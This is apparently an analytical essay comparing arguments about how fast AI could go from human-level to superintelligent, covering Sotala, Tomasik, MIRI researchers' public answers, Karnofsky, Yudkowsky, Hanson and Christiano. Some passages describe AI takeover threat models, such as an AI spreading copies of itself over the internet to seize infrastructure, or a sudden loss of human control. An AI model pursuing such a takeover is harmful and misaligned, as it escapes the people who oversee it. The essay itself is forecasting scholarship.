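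AlphaGo Zero trained in three days, but DeepMind published its design nineteen months after AlphaGo's match with Lee. Part of that gap was the usual publishing delay, and the rest was research. Fodor's argument is very strong as long as people do the research, but it weakens as AI takes over the work. He expects the need for experiments to keep progress slow even then, because greater intelligence doesn't make a physical test run faster. That is right for drugs and bridges, but an experiment in AI research is usually a computer program, and more or faster chips shorten it.

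### Fields with quick checks and fields with slow ones

Sotala replies to Hibbard that learners can get feedback without live interaction. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in published games than playing opponents, and AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. He admits that self-play works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas a program that practised conversation against its own model of people would only rehearse its existing mistakes. But AI could test its predictions against the many conversations recorded on the internet, as fast as it could download them. He thinks software security and mathematics need little contact with the outside world. Physics probably needs new experiments, but AI could start with the subjects it can master fastest, and those alone might give it enough power.

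Language models largely support the point about recordings. They learned to converse mostly from text that people had written to each other, which Hibbard's argument gave little reason to expect. But Sotala doesn't mention that a recording of a doctor giving advice can't show what would have happened if the advice had been different. For a similar reason, a commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* suspects that data gathered without a particular agent involved may be of limited use to that agent. Developers seem to have found the same, because after training a model on text, they train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks.

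This second stage works best on tasks that a computer can score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model already trained on text and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians rose from about 16% to 71%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

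Drug development shows how slow testing can limit the gains from AI. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, announced in early 2021 that it had gone from choosing a biological target to choosing a candidate drug for a lung-scarring disease in about eighteen months. Results from the first trial in patients, which had 71 participants, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AI had sped up the computer work, but the company still had to recruit patients and wait for their lungs to respond. Long-range forecasting has the same problem, since a three-year forecast takes three years to score.

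The contrast fits Sotala's suggestion that AI would start with the easy subjects. It also makes rapid mastery of mathematics and programming weak evidence of how soon AI would master medicine. AI research fits his argument better than medicine does, since most of its experiments run on computers.

### Days or weeks

Sotala found no practical lower bound on how long AI would need to become superhuman, and he writes at the end of his paper's preprint that takeovers within "mere days or weeks" still seem plausible.

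A lower bound, meaning a proof that something must take at least a certain amount of time, would be useful, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it will happen quickly. We have no lower bound on the time it will take to cure Alzheimer's disease, for example, but we don't expect a cure within days. Most of what we know about how long hard projects take comes from experience with similar projects, which is evidence even though it isn't proof.

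The preprint contains no calculation that produces an estimate of days or weeks. The one rate it mentions, twenty to one, would compress a ten-year apprenticeship into six months. The rest of the argument is that AI *could* have a larger working memory, learn from less data, and master mathematics and use it to write better software. Each is a reasonable possibility, but together they don't establish how long the process would take. The philosopher David Thorstad has a similar complaint about Bostrom. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but are not evidence that it will.

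Sotala asks whether Lawrence's limits rule out a fast takeoff, and he makes a good case that they don't. He also names two things that could slow such a takeover. Many of the advantages he lists depend on how much hardware the AI has. And by the time general AI exists, people will have many narrower AI systems, some of which could detect it and respond. He leaves the second point outside the paper's scope, although it bears directly on whether a takeover in a few weeks is realistic.

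The version Sotala revised for the journal *Physica Scripta* is more careful. Its abstract says only that AI could probably improve substantially on human intelligence despite real limits to prediction. It drops the sentence about days or weeks and the suggestion that AI might master fields that are now too hard for people. The revision also weakens the preprint's premise that there is a "strong reason" to expect AI to form roughly human-like mental representations. It says that the models inside machine-learning systems were much more limited than human ones and would probably remain different. He didn't abandon the idea of a fast takeoff, since the new introduction still says that AI might gain significant real-world abilities in "a relatively brief time". But that could mean a year or two, which the evidence supports far better than two weeks.

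### Tomasik's case for gradual change

Tomasik, a colleague of Sotala's, did not share his view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, which he published in May 2014 and was still revising in 2017, he argues that a "soft" takeoff, in which AI changes society step by step in many places at once, is more likely than a "hard" one, in which one project's system races ahead of everyone else's. He had leaned for years towards Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be sudden, until a friend argued that human-level minds would need too much computing power. He put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, barring a great disaster.

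His most original argument is that progress should, if anything, be faster before AI starts to improve itself than afterwards. People already improve AI, and they are much smarter than the systems they work on. It is usually easier to improve something far less intelligent than you are than something equally intelligent. A company catching up with a market leader has a similar advantage, because it can see what to copy.

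He also warns against reading too much into exponential equations. Suppose an AI system stands at 100 on some scale and people add 10 points a year. If the system then takes over this work and improves itself by 2% a year, it gains only 2 points in the first year and needs about eighty years to get back to gaining 10 points a year. Exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, but how soon depends on the rate, which can't be learned from the equation alone.

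Tomasik boils Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff down to six arguments and answers each:

| Bostrom's reason to expect speed | Tomasik's reply |
|---|---|
| One missing insight could bring dramatic progress | AI has moved in small steps; even a major advance might only halve an error rate |
| AI that learns to read could suddenly absorb the internet | Weaker readers would have absorbed it already |
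| Success would attract far more money for hardware | Perhaps 10 to 50 times as much, and most of it before human level |
| More researchers would join | They would need years of experience first |
| AI would come to dominate its own improvement | The world economy also feeds on its own growth, and it hasn't exploded |
| A focused project could outrun the rest of the world | IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took about 15 people four years, using tools that millions had built |

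The reply about money has held up well. Companies spent heavily on AI before it reached human level, so less of the increase in spending is left to happen suddenly. The reply about insights is harder to judge because it depends on how complicated intelligence is. Tomasik quotes Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds AI safety research, disagreed with Hanson. It thought a few insights might let AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas, so a simple learning method could produce a complicated system. Language models support this view, since much the same training method produces skill at translation, programming and mathematics. But those skills arrived over several years and a series of ever larger models, which supports Tomasik's view that progress would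 be gradual.

Tomasik's scepticism about games has held up less well. A Go program scores every legal move, and he doubted that this approach could extend to the real world, where the options are almost unlimited. Language models get around this problem in writing by choosing one token at a time from a fixed list, much as a Go program chooses among legal moves. He also thought that common sense and planning were not problems "you can just bypass by scaling up". Developers have since got much further by scaling than he expected, though they have also made many changes of method.

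Tomasik concedes that speed and copying are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and its owners could run many copies. If getting well past human level takes fifty years of research at human speed, researchers who work a hundred times faster could do it in six months. Tomasik replies that the advantage might be a one-off jump in output without a lasting rise in the growth rate, and that every well-equipped group would have it. The second reply is about who wins and doesn't show that the takeoff would be slower.

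Tomasik estimates that going from human-level AI to AI significantly smarter than all of humanity combined would take "at least years if not decades", unless hardware became vastly more efficient. He thinks a takeover within months, days or hours is "pretty improbable". His claim and Sotala's are partly about different things. Sotala asks when AI could become a dominant actor, which might not require being smarter than everyone put together. Tomasik also says that an AI system with only human-level intelligence might be able to take control of human infrastructure by spreading copies of itself over the internet. He did not speak for the whole institute. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, by Lukas Gloor, devotes a section to the claim that the transition from human to superhuman intelligence could be rapid.

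## What MIRI researchers told the public when asked

Sotala and Tomasik could choose which objections to answer in their papers. MIRI's staff also took questions from strangers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Nate Soares answered questions there in June 2015, several staff members did in October 2016, and Buck Shlegeris did in November 2019. Most of the questions were about MIRI's research and funding. The few answers about the speed of AI progress vary more than MIRI's reputation suggests.

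### Soares on a fast takeoff

Less than two weeks after Soares became MIRI's executive director, someone asked him when AI would arrive. He replied "Eventually", then gave a 90% confidence interval of perhaps 5 to 80 years, assuming no global catastrophe came first. He added that this amounted to saying he didn't know.

His forecast runs from 2020 to 2095, or 5 to 80 years after 2015. The midpoint depends on how one reads the interval. If he was thinking in ratios, it is 20 years, which is four times 5 and a quarter of 80, giving a date of 2035. If he was counting years, it is 42.5 years, giving a date of about 2058.

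Soares was more confident about what would happen next, and "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff, though he didn't say how many days or months he meant. He thought it would be hard to build an AI system that didn't rapidly improve itself if it was better than people at designing AI and could change its own software and get new hardware. The best systems might be very short of hardware, or everyone running one might remove its incentives to improve itself, but he considered both exceptions unlikely. He found it more plausible that the first such system would prevent every intelligence explosion, including its own, though he thought even developers who were trying to achieve this would find it difficult.

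Ryan Carey suggested another exception. Self-improvement might bring small returns near the human level and large ones only far above it, so the first superhuman system could improve for a while and then stall. Soares replied that if he were in that system's place, with a readable version of his own source code, money to speed up his thinking and the ability to copy himself for experiments, he thought he would be superintelligent "pretty quickly". He added that hardware didn't look like the bottleneck.

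This reply is weakest where it relies on readable source code. Neither the developers nor the system can read the numbers in a neural network as an engineer reads a program. Improving the system usually means training and testing a new version, which takes chips and time. Copies would still help, but they need chips too. Developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so the hardware exception is harder to dismiss than it was in 2015.

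Soares also mentioned a recent dinner at which every AI scientist there, including some who doubted the long-term dangers, said they expected a fast takeoff. This puzzled him, because a survey by Bostrom had found that to be a minority view. A reader suggested that the first person to speak might have been someone the others respected and followed.

### What might speed AI up or slow it down

MIRI had made a longer case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 paper by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who was MIRI's director before Soares. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. They thought the date of human-level AI was very hard to predict, so they listed factors that could speed up or delay its arrival.

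| Factor | Effect on progress | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | Faster | Computing power had grown exponentially for decades |
| Better algorithms | Faster | A mathematical insight can cut the computation a task needs many times over |
| Massive datasets | Faster | Data had driven the largest gains in translation and speech recognition |
| Psychology and neuroscience | Faster | The brain is a working example to learn from |
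| Accelerated science | Faster | More researchers worldwide, with better tools |
| Economic incentive | Faster | Employers want cheaper and more reliable workers |
| First-mover incentive | Faster | Governments and companies would race once AI looked close |
| End of Moore's law | Slower | Chips might stop improving at their historical rate |
| Depletion of easy discoveries | Slower | Each advance may take more effort than the last |
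| Societal collapse | Slower | A great disaster would stall research |
| Disinclination | Slower | People might decide not to build machines more powerful than themselves |

MIRI researchers use chess as an example of better algorithms. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions a second, and by 2003 Deep Junior played at a similar level using a hundredth as many. On these figures, the efficiency of chess software doubled about every eleven months. The comparison is rough because Deep Blue relied on special-purpose chips, but it shows that software can advance quickly without better hardware.

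The list has held up well. Hardware, data and commercial rivalry have all driven AI since 2012, while neuroscience has probably contributed less than many people expected. MIRI now promotes disinclination, because it wants development to stop. But the eleven factors can't produce a date unless someone estimates how large each one is. Their argument for an intelligence explosion has a similar gap. It relies on the advantages of software over brains, but those advantages don't establish that each round of improvement would make the next one come sooner.

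### One answer in October 2016

MIRI (2016) held its question session in October, during its largest fundraising drive to date. Readers asked roughly thirty questions, including whom MIRI would hire next, how a layman could judge its mathematics, and whether its idea of friendly AI included animals. Three of the questions were about what would follow if powerful AI arrived within a stated time.

One of the three asked what MIRI would do if it had credible evidence that Google would create human-level AI within five years. Another asked what it would do if strong AI were clearly a year away and nobody had worked out how to make it safe. The thread shows no reply to either question. A plan for a one-year timeline would have shown how seriously MIRI took the possibility.

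The third got an answer from Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's new research programme on machine learning. The reader asked whether MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's view that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and what signs would show that it was near. Taylor said she shared the view. She named four signposts:

1. how well current algorithms do on tasks that need various abilities;
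2. how much of that performance depends on programmers adjusting the system for each task;
3. how much better hardware should improve it;
4. whether many credible AI researchers think transformative AI is close.

She said the possibility had also shaped her work. For planning purposes, her team had asked what research it would do if it knew that human-level AI was technically possible in about 20 years, using methods much like the deep learning of 2016 (training neural networks with many layers). Much of the resulting research dealt with AI that carries out limited tasks and might not improve itself at all. Elsewhere in the session she said that early arrival is worth planning for even if it isn't the most likely case, because less safety research will have been done by then, so each extra piece matters more.

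### Where the 10% came from

Taylor endorsed a number that Karnofsky (2016), who led Open Philanthropy, had set out for the organization five months earlier in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His detailed definition of transformative AI covered three kinds of system. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms society. The second could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third was surveillance, weapons or other AI technology with effects on the same scale.

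Karnofsky put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. Because his 10% is a minimum, someone who put the chance at 12% and someone who put it at 90% could both agree with him. Taylor's agreement therefore shows little more than that she didn't think the possibility remote.

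He found surveys and trends in computing power of limited use and relied mainly on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI couldn't. The most important question was whether each intellectual skill needs its own method or a few general methods could cover nearly all of them.

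Deep learning's success suggested that a few more advances might be enough, and Karnofsky thought one to three might be, if they were as general as deep learning. The best error rate in a major image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%, and related methods had then worked on speech, video games and Go. None of the listed problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined estimates gave a probability of 10% or more.

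Karnofsky was open about the weaknesses of his estimate. His advisers were friends of his and not a representative sample, and the list was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check it. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the probability. When he called the figure moderately robust, he partly meant that several more months of work would be unlikely to change it, which doesn't rule out its being wrong. He didn't give 10% to every exciting technology, since he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. Open Philanthropy later described its view of AI as "very contentious".

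Just over half of the 20 years have passed. Karnofsky's reasoning has held up well, since the transformer, a network design from 2017, proved about as general as the advances he had in mind. His probability is almost impossible to score, because "at least 10%" is compatible with transformative AI either arriving or not arriving by 2036.

### Taylor's signposts in 2026

The first signpost has changed the most. In 2016 the best examples of AI ability were playing board games and video games and labelling photographs. Language models can now do many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, though certainly not all, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

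Programmers also adjust systems much less for each task. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems. However, some of the adjustment now happens during training, when developers give models a great deal of practice in programming and mathematics. High scores in those subjects are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than Taylor assumed in asking the question.

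As for hardware, Transformer finds little hard evidence that making models larger will stop working soon. Researchers can predict some of the gains using *scaling laws*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020. These laws relate a model's size, data and computing power to how accurately it predicts text. But as MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* points out, nobody knows what level of accuracy would amount to human-level ability. So the third signpost gives reason to expect further progress, but doesn't show how much more is needed.

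Rodriguez introduces an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving by the end of the decade. Kokotajlo finds that many of the researchers he talks to at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect something like it. This evidence is second-hand, and Kokotajlo has his own forecast to defend. His median is 2029, with a 10–20% chance of a long plateau. Surveys are a better guide to what the whole field thinks.

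All four signposts point to transformative AI being closer than it looked in 2016. But Taylor never said what result on any of them would mean it was near, so we can't use them to estimate how close it is. They also aren't evidence about the speed of takeoff.

### Shlegeris on the other side of the argument

Shlegeris split his time at MIRI between technical work and recruitment, and he made clear that he was speaking for himself. When a reader asked whether takeoff would be continuous or discontinuous, he said he didn't know. The simple mathematical models he made up for himself mostly came out continuous. AI Impacts, a research group, had also moved him towards a slow takeoff by cataloguing technologies that improved without sudden jumps. Yet he sometimes felt that something had to "click" before a system could be smart in certain important ways. Paul Christiano's arguments for a slow takeoff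 persuaded him when he talked to Christiano, and his colleagues' arguments for a fast one somewhat persuaded him when he talked to them. (Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question at length in 2021.)

He also discussed Christiano's numerical definition of a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has ever doubled in four years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which is within the range that CeSIA's textbook gives for a slow takeoff.

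Slow growth in AI's abilities could still end in a sudden loss of control. Shlegeris compared this to an army that gains strength day by day until it can overthrow the president, who loses control suddenly on the day of the coup.

### What MIRI says now

MIRI has since become much more definite about timelines. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, written no earlier than October 2024, it says that it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Soares's 2015 interval included 80 years, and was for "AI" rather than superintelligence, so MIRI now expects a harder achievement sooner. About two years have passed without superintelligence, but this hardly counts against MIRI, which said only that so early a date wouldn't surprise it.

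MIRI says it has no formal method for calculating a date. It bases its estimate on recent progress and on the tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people now devoted to AI. If current methods stop improving, it expects companies to look for others. Yudkowsky guesses that superintelligence requires between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer. If one arrives about every eight years, two would take about sixteen years, while present methods could be enough if none is needed. His guess therefore covers most of MIRI's range.

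The argument about money is reasonable but incomplete. More researchers will find a missing idea sooner, but nobody knows how many ideas are missing. MIRI itself cites fusion power, which people have said is twenty years away for the past fifty years. It also accepts that language models might stop improving and that researchers might struggle to make progress.

Soares and Yudkowsky discuss similar questions on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they call the exact date a "hard call" that they don't claim to be able to make. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They are also unsure whether language models are the shortest path, and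 in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* they suggest that other approaches may reach superintelligence soon if language models don't.

Soares and Yudkowsky answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They rely on *threshold effects*, in which a small change in a cause produces a large change in the result. A nuclear reaction, for example, depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. At 0.99, fewer than one in 20,000 of the original number remain after a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. AI that builds better AI could have a similar threshold, but Soares and Yudkowsky say they don't know where it is.

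Their other example is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. They suggest that making a model three or four times larger might be enough to set off a takeoff. By their figures, models grew by that much five or six times in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Each enlargement brought new abilities, but none set off a takeoff. A later one still might, but anyone who expects it has to explain why it would differ from the earlier ones.

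MIRI researchers think it "decently likely" that AI will improve itself into superintelligence with unprecedented speed. They say their central argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on this, but they see the possibility of a fast takeoff as a reason to act early.

### How much weight the answers deserve

MIRI's staff already had reasons to believe that AI would matter soon when people asked them about it. Their institute raises money to deal with the danger and now campaigns to stop the technology. That doesn't make them wrong, and several of their answers are not what someone would say just to win support. Soares said he didn't know when AI would come, and Shlegeris publicly doubted a view that many of his colleagues held.

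Selection biases MIRI researchers' estimates more than exaggeration does. Shlegeris said he would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought the chance of human-level AI within 50 years was below 30%. If estimates in a population were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average would be 50%. If only people with estimates of 30% or above took such jobs, the average among staff would be 65%, even though nobody had exaggerated or changed their mind. A poll of an institute like MIRI therefore tells us little about what informed people in general believe.

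The opinions are also less independent than they look. Taylor agreed with Karnofsky, whose foundation had given MIRI a grant earlier that year. Karnofsky relied on a small group of friends and on a review of past forecasts by Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI for Open Philanthropy. When several people reach the same estimate after reading each other's work, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among as many strangers. Readers also can't check some of the reasons. Shlegeris said that several AI safety groups, including MIRI, held beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share even with each other.

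The reasons MIRI researchers gave in public are more useful than their probabilities because other people can test them. Soares expected a fast takeoff partly because he thought hardware would not hold AI back. If AI systems that do research spend most of their time waiting for chips, then by his reasoning a slower takeoff is more likely.

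## Evolution and past technologies as guides to the speed of AI progress

MIRI's comparison between human and chimpanzee brains comes from a longer argument about evolution in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, so its record might show whether further improvements in intelligence get harder. People who expect a slower takeoff tend to look instead at the history of technology, where most technologies have improved in small steps.

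### How long better brains took to evolve

A fairly modest change to the brain seems to have given humans abilities far beyond those of chimpanzees, such as landing on the Moon. Yudkowsky says the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", and thinks most of the gap in ability comes from how the brain processes information. He argues that organs can change size quickly when natural selection favors it, so if a bigger brain were enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

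Yudkowsky relies more on the timing of human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with an ape-sized brain, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement in intelligence had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. One objection is that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. Yudkowsky replies that brain size, tools and campfires all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

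He also argues mathematically that mutations that improved the brain must have kept bringing sizeable advantages, or human evolution would have stalled. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone in a population of *N*, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is about 0.06% and spreading takes about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years.

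This shows that the reproductive benefits of intelligence stayed large, which isn't quite the same as intelligence staying easy to improve. If everyone wants to mate with the cleverest person in the group, being very slightly cleverer can lead to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree.

Culture is a bigger problem for the argument. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so landing on the Moon also required language, writing and a large population that could build on earlier generations' knowledge. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, AI can't repeat it, because AI already starts with what people have written down. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, since we can't copy a skill from one head to another as AI systems could. That is possible,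 but he has no way to measure how far past it we are.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's main question is how large the *return on cognitive reinvestment* is, meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. People have used their intelligence to invent farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to improve their own brains in this way. Human brains improved through natural selection, an outside pressure that stayed fairly steady. An AI system that redesigned itself would be the source of its own improvement, and each improvement would make it better at producing more.

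His model is again a nuclear chain reaction, this time in the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. At the same *k* without those late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on both how long each round takes and how much growth it produces. In AI, a round that involves changing software is quick, while one that involves building a chip factory is very slow.

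Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes:

- In a *fizzle*, *k* is below 1. Each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last, and self-improvement peters out.
- In a *combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. AI speeds up the world economy, which keeps growing exponentially at a higher rate.
- In an *explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so one system quickly leaves everyone behind.

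He expects the explosion, but he can't estimate *k* and concedes that his model makes only vague qualitative predictions. Evolution is some evidence against a fizzle, but much weaker evidence for an explosion over a combustion, because no brain has ever redesigned itself.

He also says he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach ours, since nearly all the evolution that led to human intelligence had happened by the time *Homo erectus* appeared. But AI has gained abilities in a different order than our ancestors did. Language models could write essays and computer code before robots could reliably handle unfamiliar objects, so there was no year in which AI was at the level of *Homo erectus*.

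### Hanson's four transitions

In the 2008 debate, Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. He preferred an *outside view*, which means predicting an event from how similar ones went. He counted about four occasions when growth became much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. From these he inferred that another transition might be due within a century or so, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

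Hanson's forecast is hardly a slow one, so he and Yudkowsky were further apart on who would take off than on how fast.

Yudkowsky objects that everyone who takes an outside view chooses different past events to compare with AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. Another critic used past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Trends can also change when their causes do. If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months and are then replaced by programs running on those chips, each doubling also makes the engineers twice as fast. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but he thinks faster engineers would produce faster progress.

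He is right that the old trend would be a poor guide once AI did the engineering. That is a good reason to expect acceleration, but we can't infer from it how much to expect, and Hanson's four cases are far too few to support a doubling time of weeks.

### What evolution was selecting for

According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument, although he still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that chimpanzees are useless at science because natural selection never favored that ability. Evolution gradually improves whatever helps an animal reproduce, but abilities it isn't selecting for can appear suddenly as a side effect.

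AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage of development. If a feature makes AI much more useful, they will try to include it as early as they can, even in a crude and expensive form. A company that can build a program with a tenth of a programmer's ability will sell it and learn from its customers how to build a better one. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly for AI than it did for apes.

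Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this misses what the human case shows about possible designs for minds. Evolution added fairly few genes to an ape, and the resulting species could eventually build nuclear power stations, even though its ancestors had needed only to chip stones and outwit each other. So at least one small change to a mind brings a very wide range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across another.

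Both points are sound, but Christiano's is more useful for forecasting. Human evolution shows that such a leap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often AI developers would encounter one. It is a single case, and a biased one, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to study it. AI has also developed more as Christiano described so far. Companies sold language models while they were still unreliable, and used the money and experience to make better ones.

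### Slow takeoff as faster growth

Under Christiano's definition, which Shlegeris discussed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He thought weaker AI would make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before stronger AI could make it grow by 100%, and that the two would probably be years apart.

He concluded that a slow takeoff means more change early on. In a fast takeoff, life stays fairly normal until one system overtakes everyone, while in a slow one AI has already upended the economy by the time superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this misleading. The changes come earlier relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the changes may not come any sooner.

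Output doubles over four years if it grows by 3%, 8%, 20% and then 50%. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's definition, even though people would have seen only about two years of obviously strange growth before that year.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI can also fail the test. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part grows twentyfold every year, while the rest stays the same. Total output rises by 19% in the first year and by 319% in the second. It more than doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, even though AI's output has grown at the same rate throughout.

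Yudkowsky distrusted output as a measure for a different reason. Laws and slow institutions prevent people from using much of the technology they already have, so AI that could build houses might still have to wait for planning permission. He expected world economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until superintelligence killed everyone. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy who joined part of the 2021 discussion, avoided some of this problem by defining AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, *assuming* that people used it wherever it was profitable. However, nobody can observe this hypothetical growth directly, as statisticians can with actual growth.

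### The argument of 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated for several hours on the chat platform Discord in September 2021 and returned to the subject that autumn.

Christiano and Yudkowsky first discussed whether weaker versions of a powerful AI would give people warning. Christiano said that AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought it might come only a month or even an hour before, because of threshold effects like the one in a nuclear reactor. He also said that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled 10% as many transactions.

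Christiano proposed watching for the moment when AI doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research. The speed might double again after six months, then after another three, and so on. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers when its ability is doubling every ten seconds rather than every year. This is his best argument, because it replaces a vague dispute about smoothness with something people can measure. But it isn't very reassuring, because if the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would take less than a year.

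Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, always held the research back. Christiano agreed that his prediction would then fail. He also thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up research and then suddenly changed their minds.

Much of the argument was about Go. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a break from the trend. Christiano answered with *Elo ratings*, which measure playing strength from the results of games. By his estimate, Go programs had gained about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put the program eleven years ahead of the trend. Christiano had first said five or six years, but he settled on about ten after allowing for the program's extra hardware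 and flaws in the ratings. He thought the jump was possible because hardly anyone had spent serious money on Go before DeepMind. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure afterwards to make the result look predictable, but Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

In November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It seemed to need about a quarter as much practice as its predecessor, and he thought this might refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano replied that the field had already improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, and that few people were competing in it.

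That reply rests on his main claim, that big jumps happen in neglected fields and become rarer as a field attracts more money and people. He expected AI to develop like aircraft, semiconductors or solar panels, and considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible precedent. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come from a prototype that few people had worked on.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that past events supported his view without making predictions of his own. The complaint is fair, but Christiano's theory is also hard to refute, because it allows for jumps wherever investment has been low. His forecast about programming was clearer. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on coding speed well before any takeoff. This is roughly what has happened. Yudkowsky's theory also allows for it, because he expected the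 chain reaction he predicted to start only when AI could improve itself without much human help.

### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

Each man thought the history of technology supported his view. The best data come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump in progress, partly by offering the public a bounty for suggestions, and then found historical data on what each invention improved.

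The researchers measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years and *robust* if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

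They examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events caused these jumps:

| Event | What improved | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
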